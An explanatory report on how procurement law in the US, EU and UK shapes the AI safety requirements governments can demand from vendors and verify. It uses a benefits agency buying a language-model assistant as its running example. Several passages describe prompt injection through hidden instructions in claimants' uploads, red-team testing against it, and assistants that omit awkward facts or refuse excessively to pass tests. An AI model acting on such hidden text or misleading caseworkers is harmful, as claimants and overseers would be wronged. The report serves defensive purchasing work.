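# How public procurement rules shape which AI safety properties governments can demand and verify

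## How a public purchase works and where a safety requirement enters it

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by public bodies from outside suppliers. It covers road repairs, office furniture and the software a welfare office uses to handle claims. Public authorities in the EU spend around €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, about 15% of the Union's GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. The UK Government's explanatory notes to the *Procurement Act 2023* put the British figure at around £300 billion, a third of all public expenditure.

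Governments buy most of their AI through public procurement. The purchase is therefore one of the few points when a public body can insist on a safety property, meaning a feature of an AI system or its supplier that bears on harm, such as an error rate, resistance to manipulation or a duty to report incidents. How far an official can insist on such a property, and whether anyone can check it later, depends on procurement law, which legislators wrote to address other concerns.

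### Why procurement law exists

Officials who buy for the state spend other people's money and seldom bear the cost of a bad purchase. They may take bribes, favour friends or simply return to a supplier they already know. Procurement law limits this discretion. It opens contracts to competition so that any capable firm can bid, and it requires buyers to treat bidders equally, publish the rules beforehand and account for their decisions afterwards. The aim is value for money, which need not mean the lowest price. A pre-adoption draft of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2026 reform proposal adds the aims of public trust and preventing corruption and bid-rigging.

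These aims appear in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal purchases, and in the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), which member states have written into national law. Section 12 of the UK Parliament's *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) lists value for money, public benefit, the sharing of information and integrity, and requires buyers to treat suppliers alike unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. In the EU, equal treatment also supports the single market, so a Spanish city cannot prefer a Spanish software firm just because it is Spanish. The UK Government's *Covered Procurement Objectives* guidance explains that Britain's earlier rules came from treaty principles meant to create this cross-border market.

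These rules both help and hinder AI safety. The duty to publish helps by forcing a buyer to write down what it means by "safe". But equal treatment stops an official from quietly passing over a vendor because of a well-founded suspicion, and a requirement that only one company can meet looks like favouritism even when it is sensible. A losing or excluded bidder can bring a bid protest, a legal challenge to how the buyer ran the purchase. That risk gives officials a reason to prefer requirements they can defend on paper to ones that might matter more.

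### One purchase, from the need to the end of the contract

Suppose a benefits agency wants a language model to help its caseworkers by answering questions about eligibility rules, summarising claimants' files and drafting letters. A caseworker would still decide each claim.

The agency starts with a need, such as a backlog, along with a budget and some idea of what could go wrong. At this stage it also determines whether the system falls into a legal risk class. US federal policy classes a system as high-impact AI if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The EU AI Act applies its strictest product requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Officials then study the market, talk to vendors and choose how to buy. They may run an open competition, negotiate with a shortlist or order from a catalogue of pre-arranged contracts. Some US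 agencies can also use an "other transaction" (OT), an agreement mainly for research and prototypes that falls outside the FAR.

Next the agency publishes the solicitation, the document that invites bids and states the requirements, the scoring method and the contract terms. The agency can revise it freely before publication. After that, it must at least tell every bidder about any material change and give them time to respond, and a big enough change means starting again. Vendors send questions, then bids. The agency removes unfit bidders and offers that miss a mandatory requirement, scores the rest, names a winner and deals with any protest.

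The contract then runs, often for years. The vendor installs the assistant, and the agency tests it, accepts it, pays for it and monitors its performance. At some point the vendor will probably want to replace the underlying model. When the contract ends, the agency has to recover its data, make sure the vendor deletes its copies, and move the work to a successor. The UK Parliament included these later stages in the legal definition of procurement, which under the UK Act means the award of, entry into and management of a contract.

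The agency has the most bargaining power while it is drafting the solicitation, when it can demand almost anything but has little experience of the product. Two years later, it knows how the assistant fails but has only the rights it thought to include in the solicitation.

### Four places for a safety demand

A selection criterion tests the bidder's fitness to do the work, as distinct from the quality of its offer. Article 58 of the EU Directive lets buyers assess a firm's professional standing, finances and technical ability, provided each test is related and proportionate to the contract. American officials call the same inquiry "responsibility". A bidder that fails is excluded, but general fitness earns no points later, although EU law makes an exception for the quality of the staff who will do the job. Selection criteria are useful for checking things such as whether the firm has ever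 run an adversarial test on a deployed system, but they reveal rather little about the system on offer.

A technical specification is a requirement that the product itself must meet for a bid to be accepted. Under Article 42, the buyer sets it out in the procurement documents. It describes the characteristics of the product and may also refer to how the product is made. A buyer can use it to set a minimum, and an offer that falls short is rejected whatever its price. The minimum is hard to set because the agency gets one bid or none if it is too high, and every vendor passes if it is too low. An offer that far exceeds the minimum also gets no more credit than one that barely meets it.

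An award criterion is a published factor on which the buyer scores acceptable bids against each other. A bid with a wide safety margin earns more points, but a low price can make up for a weak safety score. Suppose safety carries 10 points of 100 and price carries 40, with the cheapest bid getting all 40 and more expensive bids a proportionate share. If a vendor beats its rival by six points on safety but bids €1.2 million against €1 million, it gets 33.3 points for price, 6.7 fewer than the rival, and loses if the two tie on everything else. Other policy goals also take up some of the points. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Government orders that public spending must back British jobs and skills* (2026) announced a new weighting in public contracts to support British jobs and local communities.

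A performance condition is a contract term that binds the winner while the contract runs. Article 70 of the Directive allows such terms if the buyer announces them in the procurement documents and they are linked to the contract's subject. They include duties to report incidents and audit rights, which let the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect or test the system and its records. Of the places where a safety requirement can enter a purchase, only this one lasts as long as the contract. But it filters out nobody before the award, because bidders only have to promise to comply, and its effect then depends on whether the agency can detect breaches and is willing to enforce the term.

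An agency can address the same concern in all four places. For example, a claimant might upload a document with hidden text instructing the assistant to recommend approval. The agency could require bidders to have experience testing against such attacks (selection), require the assistant to resist a stated share of them in a trial (specification), give points for resisting more (award), and require the vendor to repeat the trial after every model change (performance). A careful buyer would probably combine at least the last three, since each covers a gap left by the others.

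Under the European Commission's reform proposal, quality criteria would normally have to carry at least 30% of the score, but a buyer could award a contract on price alone where specifications or performance conditions secure the quality. For safety, these are an adequate substitute for quality criteria only if the specification is demanding and someone checks that the performance condition is met.

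### Five kinds of safety property

The right place for a safety requirement depends on what the buyer wants to know. The table groups safety properties by the type of evidence they require and gives one example of each for the benefits assistant. The figures are illustrative.

| Kind of property | Example for the benefits assistant | Evidence | Usual place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured performance | Gives the correct eligibility rule in 97% of 500 questions that the agency's lawyers wrote | Test results | Specification or award criterion |
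| Behaviour under attack or misuse | Ignores hidden instructions in at least 198 of 200 doctored uploads | Adversarial trial | Specification, with a condition to retest |
| Documents and processes | Comes with a record of known limits, data sources and every change of model version | The documents themselves | Specification or performance condition |
| Access for testing | The agency's chosen laboratory can query the exact version in use and read its logs | A working login, tried before payment | Performance condition |
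| The developer's own conduct | The company that trained the model reports serious faults to the agency within 72 hours | Past practice, signed undertakings, later reports | Performance condition, sometimes selection |

An agency can test a system's performance and its behaviour under attack itself if it has access to the system and people who know how to test it. The results apply only to what was tested. A model that passes a test on the eligibility rules may still mislead caseworkers, for instance by leaving an awkward fact out of a summary, and an agency that tests with a fixed set of doctored files learns little about how the model would respond to attacks that nobody has yet invented.

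For documents and processes, the agency can easily confirm that the paperwork exists, but it is much harder to confirm that it is true. Access for testing does not by itself make the assistant safer, but it belongs on the list because without it the agency has to trust the vendor's figures for the other kinds of property.

Requirements on the developer's own conduct cause the most legal trouble. The bidder is often a reseller or integrator that licenses the model from another company, and the agency has no contract with that company. The agency then needs a flow-down, a duty on the main contractor to bind its own suppliers to a contract term, but the bidder may be unable to get the developer to agree. In the EU, Recital 97 in the Directive's explanatory preamble also excludes criteria and conditions that concern a firm's general corporate policy. A duty to report faults in the model that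 the caseworkers use should still be allowed. A demand that the developer follow a given safety policy for all its future models looks much more open to legal challenge, even though such a policy might matter more for the largest risks.

### What a demand has to survive

An agency can announce a requirement such as "The supplier must be a responsible developer of AI" in advance by printing it in the solicitation, but the requirement fails in almost every other respect. It describes the company as a whole, so its connection to the contract is doubtful. Two evaluators could rank the same bids in opposite orders, so the requirement gives no consistent way to compare bidders. Bidders could offer only brochures as proof, and once the contract was running, nobody could say what would count as a breach.

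A usable version is narrower. The agency announces that it will test each bidder's assistant on the same 200 doctored files under the same conditions, and that an assistant fails if it follows the hidden text in more than two of them. The vendor must repeat the test at its own cost within ten working days of any model change, and the agency may suspend payment until the assistant passes. This requirement concerns the work the agency is buying, treats bidders alike, relies on evidence they can produce in time, and specifies what happens if an assistant fails.

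The law supports most of these tests directly. In larger competitions, US, EU and UK buyers must publish their award criteria and indicate their relative importance. Article 67 of the European Union's Directive also requires buyers to be able to verify what bidders claim under an award criterion, and to do so when in doubt. This helps safety because it gives an agency a reason to ask for test access instead of a written assurance. But it also means that a buyer should not score a property it cannot verify. Where no sound measurement exists, the agency has to rely on a proxy it can check, usually a document, a procedure or a right to inspect later.

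Whether an agency can enforce a safety requirement depends less on procurement law than on the contract's drafting and the agency's staff. A contract can let the agency withhold payment, demand a fix or terminate. Termination is a weak threat if caseworkers rely on the assistant and no replacement is ready, so graduated deductions from payment may be more effective.

### The rules in force in late 2026

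The main provisions of Britain's Procurement Act took effect on 24 February 2025, and purchases that began earlier continue under the older regulations, according to Lexis+'s *Procurement Act 2023* practice note. Scottish authorities mostly follow their own rules. The Cabinet Office is still revising its guidance. It updated its *Procurement Act 2023 guidance documents* (2024) for the tender stage on 9 June 2026 and its set on managing contracts ten days later.

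In the EU, Directive 2014/24/EU still governs contracts above certain values. According to the European Parliament's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) tracker, national rules apply below those values but must respect the Directive's general principles. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed replacing it and two related directives with a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal would cut the number of procedures from five to three and give buyers more freedom to negotiate with bidders, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. Buyers would also have to consider security risks, including cyber-attacks and dependence on foreign suppliers, from planning through to contract performance.

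Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* reports that buyers would no longer be able to demand earlier public-sector experience unless the contract's complexity justified it. This would help young AI companies but remove one rough sign of reliability. Changes worth up to 15% of the contract's initial value would need no new procedure. That limit is based on cost, but a model upgrade may change how an assistant behaves without costing anything.

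None of this is binding yet, because the proposal was still before the Parliament and the Council in late October 2026. The FSFE, which campaigns for free software, was urging them in *Public Procurement Act* (2026) to base all software purchasing on the rights to use, study, share and improve the code. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating in the last quarter of 2027, and Jones Day thinks adoption before then is unlikely. Since the regulation would apply only two years after entering into force, EU buyers will probably work under the 2014 rules until about the end of 2029. The EU's model contract clauses for AI are separate and voluntary.

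Executive Order 14275 of 2025 started a rewrite of the entire US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which is still under way. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, first posted model "deviations", texts that agencies may use in place of the codified wording, and nearly all federal agencies adopted them. Formal rulemaking followed. Edwards (2026), in *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*, reported a first batch of proposed rules in June, covering 19 parts of the regulation. A second batch on 18 September covered 16 more. By then the Council had begun eight of twelve planned rulemakings and had given no date for final rules, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Wiley.

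A federal buyer in late 2026 has a codified FAR, an agency deviation that usually overrides it, and a proposed text that may replace both. The clauses in the solicitation are the safest guide to what applies to a given purchase. White House budget office memos on AI and a contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, add to these rules. The proposals affect most of the stages where a safety requirement could enter, including market research and contractor qualifications. *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (Wakeman, 2026) also lists protests and security requirements. Wiley expects the changes to Parts 12 and 15 to affect contractors most. Part 12 would ask less of vendors of commercial products, and Part 15 would significantly change how officials and vendors may communicate during a purchase.

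## What buyers may ask vendors before and during a tender

The benefits agency has to describe a safe assistant before it has seen one work on its own files. Vendors know roughly how often their product obeys hidden instructions and which attacks succeeded in their own tests, but they have little reason to tell a customer who might turn the answer into a requirement. The agency could learn more by questioning vendors and trying their products. Procurement law leaves it fairly free to do this before it publishes the solicitation, but much less free once bids arrive, when it first has real offers to examine.

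Ideally the agency would run a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make each product fail, then study the failures and correct its requirement before vendors submit their final bids. The procedure it chose at the start mostly determines whether it can do all of this.

### Market research in the United States

Part 10 of the FAR, as currently worded on the government's *FAR Overhaul* website, requires federal agencies to do market research before they write a new requirement or invite offers above a set value. Officials may gather information however they like, provided they give no firm an unfair advantage and follow the rules on confidential procurement information. In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed moving these provisions into Part 7, which covers acquisition planning, according to the American Subcontractors Association's summary, *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

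Officials must not ask potential suppliers for more than the minimum information they need to decide whether a commercial product would meet their needs. A vendor could cite that rule to refuse a request for its full internal test reports. The agency could reasonably reply that it cannot tell whether an assistant would meet its needs without knowing how it fails. Still, short, specific questions are easier to defend under the rule. For example, an agency could ask what share of hidden instructions the current version followed in its last test, rather than ask for everything the vendor has on safety.

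Part 10 also steers agencies towards products the government already has a contract for. The agency first checks whether anything on an existing governmentwide contract meets its requirements, and then whether it could change the requirements to make such a contract usable. An unusual safety requirement is an obvious one to change.

The agency can also publish a request for information, to find out what vendors can offer without committing anyone, or a draft solicitation for comment. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for defence buyers, lists both among the early exchanges that the current Part 15 encourages. A draft is particularly useful for safety because vendors can point out ambiguities in the proposed test while the agency can still easily fix them. For example, they may say it is unclear whether an assistant "follows the hidden text" if it quotes the text and warns the caseworker about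 it.

Private meetings are also lawful. The Volpe Center, a federal transport research body, lists one-on-one meetings among the accepted techniques, but it advises releasing information to all potential bidders as close to the same time as possible. An agency could go further and invite any interested vendor to submit its product to a red-team exercise before issuing the solicitation. Because taking part would be voluntary, however, the vendor would choose which version to bring, and a firm with an embarrassing fault could stay away.

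### Clarifications and negotiations with US bidders

Once proposals are in, Part 15 governs the larger negotiated purchases. The General Services Administration switched to the rewritten version on 3 November 2025. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, Koses (2025) told the agency's buyers that "negotiations" had replaced the term "discussions" and that officials had more room for "clarifications".

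A clarification is an exchange that does not change the offer. An official may seek one at any time up to the award, and may ask one bidder without asking the others, according to the government's guide *Revolutionary Changes in FAR Part 15*. The agency could ask what an unclear sentence about log retention means, or request the test report behind a figure in the bid. It could not let a bidder that failed the hidden-text test substitute a better filter, because a clarification cannot be used to correct a deficiency.

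Fixing a proposal requires negotiation, which creates duties to the other bidders. The contracting officer first evaluates the proposals and sets a competitive range, the group "best suited for further negotiation". The officer must then negotiate with every responsible bidder in that group and, at a minimum, tell each one about any deficiencies or significant weaknesses in its proposal. When negotiations end, all bidders still in the range may revise their proposals by the same deadline.

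Suppose the agency receives five proposals, keeps three, and runs its 200 doctored files through each remaining vendor's assistant, with a limit of two failures. Vendor A's assistant follows the hidden text 31 times, Vendor B's four times and Vendor C's once. The agency must tell A and B that they exceeded the limit. It must also negotiate with C, perhaps about price or slow responses, and C may revise its offer too. A bidder that learns of its faults and can fix them in effect gets a second bid. If only A had that chance, C could fairly complain that it lost to a proposal that had failed.

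The current text sets looser rules for later rounds. The agency can negotiate further with one bidder without doing so with the others, so it could return to B alone if B's first repair only partly worked. It must still send any change in the requirement itself to every competitor, for example if it decides after the tests that the requirement should also cover instructions hidden in images. Edwards notes in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* that a bidder whose suggestion prompts such a change may lose the benefit of its own idea. A vendor with a clever safeguard therefore has some reason not to disclose it until after the award.

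In *Competitive Negotiation Under The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, Vernon Edwards (2026), a former Air Force contracting official, separates promises, which can become contract terms, from descriptive essays, which officials use only to judge whether a bidder understands the work. A section headed "our approach to adversarial testing" is probably an essay. Staff working on the overhaul said in a briefing that a proposal is not deficient if the company describes a plan it might use and changes it after the award. An agency that wants the testing to happen should ask for a commitment to do it and negotiate over that commitment.

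### Why officials hold back

Congress made discussions with bidders a general requirement in 1962, with exceptions, because it wanted the Defense Department to bargain. Bidders then began to protest about how officials conducted these discussions. Edwards counts at least 2,371 decisions on the subject by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the main forum for bid protests. Discussions had to be meaningful, equal and not misleading, but officials could not coach a weak bidder or pass one firm's technical ideas to another. Contracting officers advised one another to award contracts without discussions, or else to tell bidders what was wrong with their proposals but never how to fix it. Some read their comments aloud from a memorandum and took questions in writing.

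An official who reports a red-team failure without suggesting a remedy still gives the vendor most of what it needs, since the vendor's engineers are better placed to find one. For example, the official might say, "Your assistant obeyed hidden text in 31 files, and here are ten of them." More is lost when officials don't discuss the failure with the vendor at all. Under the standard clause in US solicitations, the government still intends to award without negotiations but reserves the right to hold them.

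The overhaul's staff say they want real bargaining, including over licences and intellectual property. Edwards is doubtful. The new text says officials "must" negotiate but doesn't define "negotiate", and neither the GAO nor the Court of Federal Claims has ever held that discussions require offers and counteroffers. The rules may also change again. Comments on the proposed permanent version closed on 19 October 2026 (*FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). According to the procurement blog Inside Government Contracts, some of the differences between that version and the current text will probably affect how agencies run purchases.

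### The European procedures

Article 40 of the EU's 2014 Directive also lets a buyer consult vendors and independent experts before it launches a procurement, as long as their advice does not distort competition. If a vendor that gave advice then wants to bid, Article 41 requires the buyer to give the other bidders the relevant information that the vendor received or supplied, and enough time to use it. The buyer may exclude the vendor only if nothing else would restore equal treatment, and only after the vendor has had a chance to defend itself.

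This remedy works poorly for AI testing. If a developer helped choose the attacks for the agency's test, sharing the list would let every bidder prepare for those attacks. It would be better to share the categories of attack and have somebody else write the test files.

In an open procedure (Article 27) any firm may bid, and in a restricted procedure (Article 28) only firms on the buyer's shortlist may. Neither permits negotiation. The buyer can ask a bidder to explain or complete its documents, but the Court of Justice held in *SAG ELV Slovensko* (2012) that the answer must not amount to a new bid. The buyer can still test the assistants that bidders offer by attacking them, and reject those that fail, if it announced the test. If the buyer then finds that it tested for the wrong thing, it must either keep the flawed test or restart the procedure.

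The competitive procedure with negotiation (Article 29) gives the buyer more flexibility. The buyer negotiates over successive bids and may change the specifications if it informs every remaining bidder in writing and gives them time to adjust. It cannot negotiate the minimum requirements or the award criteria. An agency that labels its whole safety section "minimum requirements" out of caution therefore cannot revise any of it during negotiation, and would do better to use the label only for the few demands it is sure about.

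In a competitive dialogue (Article 30), the buyer publishes its needs and award criteria, discusses possible solutions with each shortlisted firm, and asks for final bids only when it knows what could work. This is the EU procedure best suited to a red-team exercise. The agency could attack three prototypes in spring, find that the worst errors come from summaries that leave out awkward facts, and invite final bids in autumn on solutions that deal with omissions. It must not reveal a firm's confidential solution to the other participants unless the firm agrees to that specific disclosure. It may pay participants, which helps smaller firms stay in the process.

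Article 26 allows negotiation and dialogue only in listed situations, such as when available products need adaptation or the buyer cannot specify its need precisely enough by reference to a standard. Buying an assistant that must be adapted to national eligibility rules would probably qualify, but a plain subscription to an office chatbot might not.

An innovation partnership (Article 31) is for something the market does not yet sell. The buyer pays one or more partners to develop it in phases, can drop partners after a phase, and may buy the result if it meets the agreed performance and cost. The end of each phase would be a natural point for testing. But the agency would have to show that no existing product met its need, which would be hard for a document assistant because language models are already widely sold.

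### The British alternative

The UK Procurement Act kept a single-stage open procedure and replaced most of the others with a competitive flexible procedure, which the buyer designs. The buyer can include demonstrations, prototypes and rounds of negotiation, provided the design is proportionate to the contract and the tender documents describe it. The buyer can use this procedure without showing that its purchase falls within a list of permitted situations. If it reserved the right to do so, it may also refine its award criteria before inviting final bids, as long as the refinement would not have changed which suppliers advanced from an earlier round.

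A British buyer that consults vendors before a tender must publish a notice about the consultation or explain why it did not. It must also exclude a vendor whose involvement gave that vendor an unfair advantage, if the buyer cannot remove the advantage any other way.

The table compares what each procedure allows once the competition has begun, assuming that the agency announced its tests in advance.

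| Procedure | Red-team exercise before the purchase | Repairs by bidders | Revised requirement before final bids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US award without negotiations | Yes | No | Only by amending the solicitation and taking revised bids |
| US competitive negotiation | Yes | Yes, for all in the competitive range | Yes, by amendment for all competitors |
| EU open or restricted | Yes, on the bids received | No | No |
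| EU competitive procedure with negotiation | Yes | Yes, until final bids | Yes, except minimum requirements and award criteria |
| EU competitive dialogue | Yes, on prototypes | Yes | Largely, within the published needs and award criteria |
| EU innovation partnership | Yes, after each development phase | Yes | Partly, since most testing follows the choice of partners |
| UK open | Yes, on the bids received | No | No |
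| UK competitive flexible | Yes | Yes, if the design provides for it | Yes, within limits on major changes |

### How often buyers use the flexible routes

European buyers rarely used competitive dialogue between 2006 and 2010. PwC, London Economics and Ecorys examined contract award notices from those years for the European Commission in *Public Procurement in Europe* (2011). Open procedures made up 73% of the notices and competitive dialogue less than 1%. Dialogue had a larger share by value because buyers kept it for big, complicated contracts. The figures show that a procedure can be lawful for years without becoming normal practice, but they are a poor guide to current use because the 2014 Directive has since widened the grounds for negotiation.

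The American evidence is less exact but suggests the same conclusion. Edwards quotes a 2003 law review article in which Whiteford found that "zealous bargaining is uncommon" even after a 1997 reform meant to encourage it. Britain's flexible procedure is still new, and few contracts awarded under it have run long enough to show whether the extra dialogue helped.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British central government, has been pressing for earlier and longer conversations with technology suppliers. *The challenges in implementing digital change* (2021) drew lessons from past NAO audits and urged departments to spend enough time and money exploring requirements with commercial partners early on. It also recommended more flexible contracting because scope and requirements may change. *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) estimated that government spends at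 least £14 billion a year on digital procurement. It found that procurement guidance did not address all the complexities of buying technology and that departments did not make full use of their own digital experts when buying it.

That last finding suggests that legal constraints are only part of the problem. If nobody on the procurement team can design an attack or read a test log, a competitive flexible procedure will lengthen meetings without much changing the contract. The NAO was writing about digital programmes in general, but a shortage of technical judgement seems likely to do more harm when a product's faults appear only under testing.

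### Favouritism, secrets and incumbents

The limits on conversation between buyers and vendors guard against real conflicts of interest. Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) lists "biased ground rules" and "unequal access to information" among the categories of contractor conflict that the GAO and the courts recognise. An AI developer that helps to write a safety test can bias the ground rules by recommending the kind of test on which its own model does well, even if the recommendation is sincere.

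Leaks are also a risk. A red-team report on a vendor's assistant describes its defences and how to get around them, which would interest both competitors and attackers. In October 2026, Inside Government Contracts highlighted a protest decision about an agency that accidentally disclosed a contractor's proprietary information. The award did not stand because the agency's attempt to remedy the disclosure was poorly designed.

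The argument about incumbents is weaker. An existing supplier talks to the agency every week under its current contract, knows the caseworkers and has seen the files. Silence during a tender leaves that advantage intact, whereas an open consultation with published answers gives newcomers some of the same knowledge. The limits also don't always protect a competitor. When only one firm bids, a rule against letting it repair a fault mainly hurts the buyer. The European Court of Auditors (2023), in *Public procurement in the EU*, found that the share of procedures with a single bidder rose from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021.

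More dialogue also has drawbacks. Each round takes staff time and delays the award, and small vendors may drop out. Defense officials warned Congress before the 1962 law that bidders who expect negotiations pad their prices to leave room for concessions, and a vendor could hold back a safety commitment for the same reason. Repair rounds can also lead to narrow fixes, because a vendor that sees the ten files its assistant failed on can block those ten without fixing the underlying weakness.

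For a system whose mistakes could have serious consequences, one round of testing and repair with a shortlist of two or three bidders seems worthwhile despite these drawbacks. The agency can guard against repairs that work only on the files vendors have seen by splitting its doctored files into two sets of a hundred before the competition starts. It shows bidders their failures on the first set, gives them all the same three weeks to make repairs, and judges the final bids on the second set, which no vendor has seen.

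## Writing safety requirements into a fixed solicitation

Once the agency publishes its solicitation, bidders price their offers against the exact wording, and evaluators must apply that wording even if the agency meant something else. Words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" are too vague for them to apply. The EU's Court of Justice considered similar language in *Commission v Netherlands* (2012). In a tender for supplying and running its coffee machines, the province of North Holland had required bidders to meet criteria for sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business. The Court held that the province had breached its duty of transparency because a reasonably careful bidder could not be sure what those criteria required.

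### From an aim to a requirement

A usable safety requirement defines a behaviour, sets a threshold, describes a test and states what proof the buyer will accept. The buyer should base the required behaviour on a specific harm it wants to prevent. The EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they deploy certain high-risk systems. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* explains how that assessment can shape the specification. For example, an authority buying facial recognition might require accuracy across demographic groups.

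It also helps to tell vendors what the system is for, because a vendor that knows its product will summarise disability claims will look for different faults from one that thinks it is selling an office chatbot. In *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a White House budget office memo that later policy has replaced, Young (2024) told US agencies to do this where the use could affect rights or safety.

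The benefits agency could set out its hidden-text requirement as follows.

| Part | Wording for the benefits assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The assistant does not act on instructions inside a claimant's document. Quoting them to warn the caseworker is not a failure. |
| Threshold | At most two failures in 200 doctored files |
| Test | The agency runs the version the bidder will deliver, once per file, with the settings caseworkers will use. Two officials judge each answer without knowing the vendor. |
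| Proof | The agency's own results, which the bidder may inspect |

An assistant that refused to read any upload would score perfectly on this test, so the agency also needs a companion requirement, such as correctly summarizing at least 190 out of 200 ordinary files. It should mix the two sets of files together so that a vendor cannot pass by making the product uselessly cautious during the safety test.

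### Prescribing a design or a result

An agency could write, "The supplier must scan every upload with a separate filtering model." This is a prescriptive specification, which tells the vendor how to build the product. Officials can easily check that the filter is there, but it may work badly, and a vendor with a better defence would have to add a filter it doesn't need or not bid. A performance-based specification states the required result and lets the vendor choose the method. It stays useful for longer as technology changes, but the buyer has to be able to measure the result.

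Procurement law generally favours specifying results over design. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds the United States, the EU and Britain for the larger contracts it covers, directs buyers to set performance and functional requirements rather than design requirements where appropriate. The UK's Procurement Act has a similar rule. Article 42 of the European Union's 2014 Directive allows a buyer to describe performance, cite technical standards or combine the two. A pre-adoption draft of the European Commission's reform would have made functional requirements the general rule, on the grounds that excessive detail reduces participation and hinders innovation.

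For AI, though, some design requirements are worth keeping. The agency could require that the assistant have no permission to change a payment record or send a letter. An engineer can check this by inspecting the account's permissions, and if the restriction works, it limits the damage from any hidden instruction, including one nobody has thought of yet. The agency would do well to prescribe what the assistant has permission to do and test how it behaves within those limits.

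### How restrictive a requirement may be

Mandatory requirements exclude some vendors. Section 3306 of title 41 of the US Code allows a civilian agency to include such restrictive provisions only as far as its needs require or another law authorises. If a vendor protests, the GAO considers whether the agency's explanation for the requirement is reasonable and stands up to logical scrutiny. The GAO can uphold a requirement even if the protester cannot meet it. Vendors must protest a requirement before the deadline for proposals, so an agency usually learns early whether the requirement is at risk of being overturned.

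GAO decisions give agencies more room where a requirement concerns national defence or human safety, allowing them to aim for the highest possible reliability and effectiveness rather than merely reasonable results. That would help an agency buying AI for air traffic control. It is less clear that a benefits assistant qualifies, although a wrongly stopped payment can leave a claimant without food or heating. An agency buying one should therefore prepare the ordinary justification, estimating how many doctored uploads it expects and how much harm a successful one could do, and citing the failure rates vendors reported during market research.

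In the EU, specifications must give bidders equal access and must not create unjustified obstacles to competition. A demanding standard can be lawful even if few firms meet it. In *Concordia Bus Finland* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted that Helsinki could award points for low bus emissions and noise even though only a few companies, including the city's own operator, could earn them. The WTO agreement also bans specifications and testing procedures that create unnecessary obstacles to international trade, but it expressly allows specifications to cover safety. The greater legal risk is in the proof a buyer requires, for instance if it accepts results only from a national laboratory that will not test foreign products.

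An EU agency that cites a technical standard must therefore add "or equivalent" and accept a bidder that proves it meets the requirements another way. If the agency instead sets a performance requirement, it cannot reject a product that complies with a recognised European or international standard addressing that requirement, provided the bidder proves that compliance delivers the required performance. A certificate for a company's management process would not be enough for the hidden-text test, because it does not cover how often the assistant obeys hidden text. Standards under the AI Act that might cover this are behind schedule. Under a related American rule, buyers who describe a need by brand name normally add "or equal" and list the features that matter.

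Article 43 allows an EU buyer to require a label as proof if the label meets several conditions. Its criteria must be objectively verifiable and concern the thing purchased. It must come from an open process in which governments, consumers, industry and campaign groups can take part. It must also be available to any interested firm, and an applicant must not have decisive influence over the body that sets its requirements. A "safe AI" badge designed by one leading developer would fail if that developer applied for it. If a label meets the other conditions but mixes product tests with rules about the whole company, the buyer cannot require the label itself but may copy the product tests into its specification.

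Under Article 44, the agency can ask for a test report from an accredited conformity assessment body, an organisation officially recognised as competent to test or certify. If the agency names a particular body, it must also accept reports from equivalent ones. If a bidder could not get the report in time through no fault of its own, the agency must accept other suitable evidence that proves compliance, such as the manufacturer's technical file. This protects small vendors, but it could leave the agency relying on a developer's account of its own tests. The agency can avoid much of that problem by running the hidden-text test itself or paying one laboratory to test every bid.

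### The link to the subject matter

EU law also requires every specification, award criterion and performance condition to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, meaning what the buyer is paying for. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), the Austrian government was buying electricity for federal offices and gave points for the renewable power a bidder could supply beyond what those offices would use. The Court of Justice accepted that a buyer could favour renewable electricity, but rejected this criterion because it concerned power that the bidder would sell to other customers.

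Suppose the benefits agency requires the model's developer to keep a company-wide safety policy, under which it stops training any model that shows certain dangerous abilities. Most of that policy concerns models the agency will never use, so the requirement looks much like the surplus electricity example. A requirement to red-team the delivered assistant plainly concerns the purchase. Requirements about how the developer made the model on offer fall between these two. Article 42 allows specifications about production, even where the process is not part of the product's material substance, if they are linked to the contract's subject matter and proportionate to its value and objectives. The agency could probably require evidence that the developer tested the supplied model for listed dangerous behaviours before releasing it.

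The Commission's proposal may widen that space. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, the leaked draft recognised indirect as well as direct links to the contract, which would settle doubts about supply-chain criteria. The European Commission says the proposal treats the working conditions of people carrying out a contract as linked to it. But Swedwatch's *The proposed EU Procurement Act* notes that the ban on requirements about "general corporate policy" remains, and raises the question of whether a company-wide human rights policy that shapes production for a contract is sufficiently linked to that contract. Swedish regions have asked suppliers for such policies for years, but less confident buyers may hold back for fear of a challenge.

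AI developers' policies raise the same question. The best argument for a link between these policies and the contract is that a company's testing and security rules shape every model it ships, including the agency's. That argument supports asking how the developer applied those rules to the supplied model, but gives much weaker support for controlling what the developer does internally with an unreleased model.

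US law has no general equivalent of the subject-matter test. The buyer asks whether a requirement serves the agency's needs, and Congress can impose conditions that apply to the whole company. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, for example, generally bars agencies from contracting with a firm that uses certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if the firm uses it only in unrelated work. A contracting officer lacks Congress's legislative power and would have to explain why buying a benefits assistant requires control over the developer's other models.

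| Demand | Likely position in the EU | Likely position in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The delivered assistant passes a red-team test | Linked | Defensible if the threshold reflects the agency's need |
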